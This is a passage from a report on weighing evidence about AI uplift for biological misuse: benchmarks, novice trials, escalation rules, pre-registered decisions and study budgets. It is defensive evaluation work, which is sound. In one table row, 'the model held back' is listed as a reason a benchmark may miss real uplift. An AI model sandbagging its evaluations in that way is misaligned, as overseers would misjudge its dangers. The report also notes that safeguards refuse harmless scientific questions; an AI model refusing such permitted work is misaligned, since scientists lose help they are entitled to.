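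Trials are also hard to compare with earlier trials. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that when a reviewer asks for results on another model, the researchers can't just rerun the study, because they would have to recruit new people. Another said that even the same people would perform differently six months later, because they would be more familiar with AI.

Experts can convert different kinds of results into a common unit, such as the risk of an outbreak. Parry and colleagues collected forecasters' estimates of that risk for imagined trial results. The estimates rose from 0.3% if 5% of people with AI complete the core tasks to 0.7% if 25% do and 1.3% if 50% do. A watcher can use this curve to convert any trial result into a level of risk and compare it with other estimates. The converted figure depends on the forecasters as well as the trial, and most of these forecasters had greatly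 overestimated how well novices would do with AI.

When results conflict, readers can choose the one they prefer. On 18 February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a laboratory trial that found no significant effect on its main outcome. Eight days later, Zhang and colleagues published a study in which AI greatly improved novices' answers to biology questions on a computer. A company that wants looser safeguards can accurately quote the first, while a campaigner who wants stricter ones can accurately quote the second. Readers can also choose between results within the laboratory paper, because its main outcome and its intermediate steps point in different directions.

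### Using a cheap indicator to trigger a costly one

The simplest ways to turn conflicting signals into a decision are the either-rule, which acts on a warning from either indicator, and the both-rule, which requires a warning from both. In the earlier example, a benchmark and a usage indicator together missed under 3% of dangers with the either-rule and 57% with the both-rule, but the either-rule gave more false alarms. These rules assume that every indicator is available for every model, which is unrealistic if one of them costs $1.9 million and takes months.

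Escalation costs less than running both indicators on every model. The watcher runs the cheap indicator on every model and a costlier, unlike one only if the first raises an alarm. Suppose a company releases 20 models, 2 of them dangerous. The benchmark's alarm level is set low, so it misses only 5% of dangerous models but falsely flags 40% of harmless ones. On average, about 9 of the 20 models then go to a trial, at a total cost of about $17 million instead of $38 million for all 20.

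If the trial can cancel the alarm, the saving comes with more missed dangers. The benchmark alone would catch 95% of dangers, but with many more false alarms. If the trial independently catches 70%, the two together catch 0.95 × 0.70, or about 67%. This is the both-rule carried out in two steps.

A company can avoid most of this loss by responding differently to each signal. Righetti separates the decision about when to start developing safeguards from the decision about when they must work reliably. He thinks recent classifiers for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to find uplift before starting would leave its users without protection for those months or delay a release. If the company starts development when the benchmark gives a signal, and makes the safeguards compulsory when the trial does, a false alarm from the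 benchmark wastes some engineering time.

Righetti also recommends deploying safeguards early, because customer feedback helps developers stop the safeguards from refusing harmless scientific questions. Until developers fix this, some of the harm from a false alarm falls on scientists.

Escalating from a cheap indicator to a trial saves nothing if the indicator always signals. Biology benchmarks are close to that point, since leading models beat experts on most of them and every new model would trigger a trial.

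### A trial every six months

Righetti therefore proposes running trials on a regular schedule instead of for each release. Developers would keep testing every model with benchmarks. About twice a year, and more often later, researchers would run a trial with several recent models and compare its result with the benchmark results. If the trial found more uplift than expected, developers would tighten the safeguards on models already in use and interpret later benchmark scores more pessimistically. Adding a model to a planned trial costs little because most costs are fixed once the participants are there. He suggests that if people needed evidence constantly, a continuous trial could recruit new participants as new models appeared.

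At the 2025 price, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million. If a model came out just too late for one trial, testing might not start for up to six months, and the trial would take two months to run. Results would then come up to nine months after the model's release if analysis took one month, or about fourteen months if analysis and writing took as long as they did in 2025.

The plan therefore depends on the developer being able to reverse a release. A company that runs its model on its own servers can strengthen the safeguards after a bad result. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He says the argument fails if nobody can roll back the release, the stakes are too high, or the next trial is too far away. A developer would therefore need the trial result before publishing a model's weights. Even when the model stays on a company's servers,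 reversal is incomplete, because users keep any instructions they have already saved.

The forecasters' curve gives a rough idea of what waiting could cost. Suppose a model raises the yearly risk of a major outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%, and safeguards could have prevented all of the increase. Nine months without them would add 0.3 percentage points of risk. If such an outbreak did $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss would be $3 billion, over 1,500 times the price of the trial. These figures are guesses about rare events, but even if the expected loss is a hundred times too high, it would still be over 15 times the price of the trial, so money is a weak reason for skipping it.

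### Deciding beforehand what a disagreement means

A watcher who interprets a disagreement only after seeing it can always find a reason to dismiss the unwelcome result. Trials already have a partial remedy. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the participants started work, and their analysis plan before anyone analysing the data knew who had been in which group. After the trial, they lowered the amount of virus that counted as a success to a fifth of the original figure, because they had supplied too little material to reach the higher amount. They still did not know who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new figure to favour one of them.

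The same precaution can apply to what a result will mean for policy. Before the trial had results, the forecasters in the study by Parry and colleagues stated how different outcomes would change their estimates of outbreak risk. After learning the outcome, some raised their estimates, although AI had helped less than most had expected. Three months had passed, so they may have had other reasons, but writing down estimates beforehand at least makes an unexpected change visible. One of Paskov's interviewees similarly suggested asking experts and decision-makers, before a study begins, how well its tasks represent the real danger.

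A developer could write its rules for a virology benchmark and a novice trial like this (the entries are an illustration, not a published standard):

| Benchmark | Trial | Possible reasons | Action fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Clear uplift | The danger is real | Make the strongest safeguards compulsory |
| Alarm | No clear uplift, in a small trial | Chance, or novices can't use the answers | Keep the safeguards and run a larger trial |
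| Alarm | Rules out any uplift that matters | Novices can't use the answers | Keep the safeguards until a trial with trained biologists |
| No alarm | Clear uplift | The model held back, or the benchmark tests the wrong skills | Treat it as an alarm and repair the benchmark |

The second and third rows differ only in the trial's ability to detect an effect, so the company has to settle that before the trial starts. Suppose that after the benchmark, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that AI doubles the odds of success and a 50% chance that it has no effect. A trial like Active Site's would miss a doubling 64% of the time and, if there were no effect, would correctly find none about 95% of the time. A non-significant result would lower the company's belief in a doubling only from 50% to 40%. If the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, the same result would lower that belief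 to 17%.

A rule can also refer to the range of effects that remain plausible. For the main outcome, Hong and colleagues estimated that people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as people without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval excludes a tripling but not a doubling. A company that had promised to relax its safeguards only if a trial ruled out a tripling could therefore have relaxed them, but not if its promise had specified a doubling. Without a promise made beforehand, the company could choose whichever standard the result met.

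No set of rules covers every case. METR's second programming trial failed because people refused to work without AI, and a table of expected results would probably not have included that outcome. The rules should therefore name who decides in unforeseen cases, preferably someone who loses nothing if a release is late.

### One larger study or a second kind

Littlewood and Wright raise the question of whether a fixed budget is better spent on two kinds of evidence or on one larger test. They do not claim to have settled it, but their model of software testing and verification can illustrate the choice. Suppose that verifying a program costs as much as another 1,000 tests. With the inputs from one of their examples, the doubt about the safety claim after entirely favourable results is:

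| | 1,000 tests | 2,000 tests | 1,000 tests and verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge of test results is certainly right | 5.3% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| The judge has a 20% chance of being wrong | 9.8% | 7.7% | 7.2% |

If the judge of the results is reliable, the only problem is too little data, so the larger test is the better choice. If the judge may be wrong, more tests soon stop helping. The doubt never falls below about 7.3%, however many tests the engineer adds, and doubling the 4,602 tests in the original example would raise it from 7.4% to 7.8%.

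Active Site's trial is closer to the first row, because its biggest weakness was that few people finished. About 630 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If costs rose in proportion, a trial of that size would cost $7.8 million, but it should cost less because the tasks and procedures already exist. METR's second programming trial is closer to the second row, because recruiting more programmers who withhold the same kinds of tasks would repeat the error.

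Setting up a second study also uses money that could have paid for participants. Suppose that any study costs $1 million to set up, and that a further $1 million of participants leaves a standard error of 4 percentage points. A budget of $4 million then buys one study with $3 million of participants, or two unlike studies with $1 million of participants each. If each design has a typical bias of $b$ points, and the biases are independent, the mean squared errors are

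$$\text{one study: } b^2 + \frac{16}{3}, \qquad \text{average of two: } \frac{b^2}{2} + \frac{16}{2}.$$

The single study has a smaller typical error than the pair if the bias $b$ is below about 2.3 points. With a bias of 1 point, the typical error is 2.5 points for the single study and 2.9 for the pair. With a bias of 5 points, it is 5.5 for the single study and 4.5 for the pair. If the two biases have a correlation of 0.5, the second design removes less of the error, and the single study does better up to a bias of about 3.3 points.

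This calculation works only if both studies estimate the same quantity in the same units, which a benchmark and a trial do not. It suits a choice like METR's between assigning individual tasks and assigning people to work with or without AI. Both designs would probably underestimate how much AI helps, because both lose keen AI users or those users' tasks, so their biases are unlikely to be independent.
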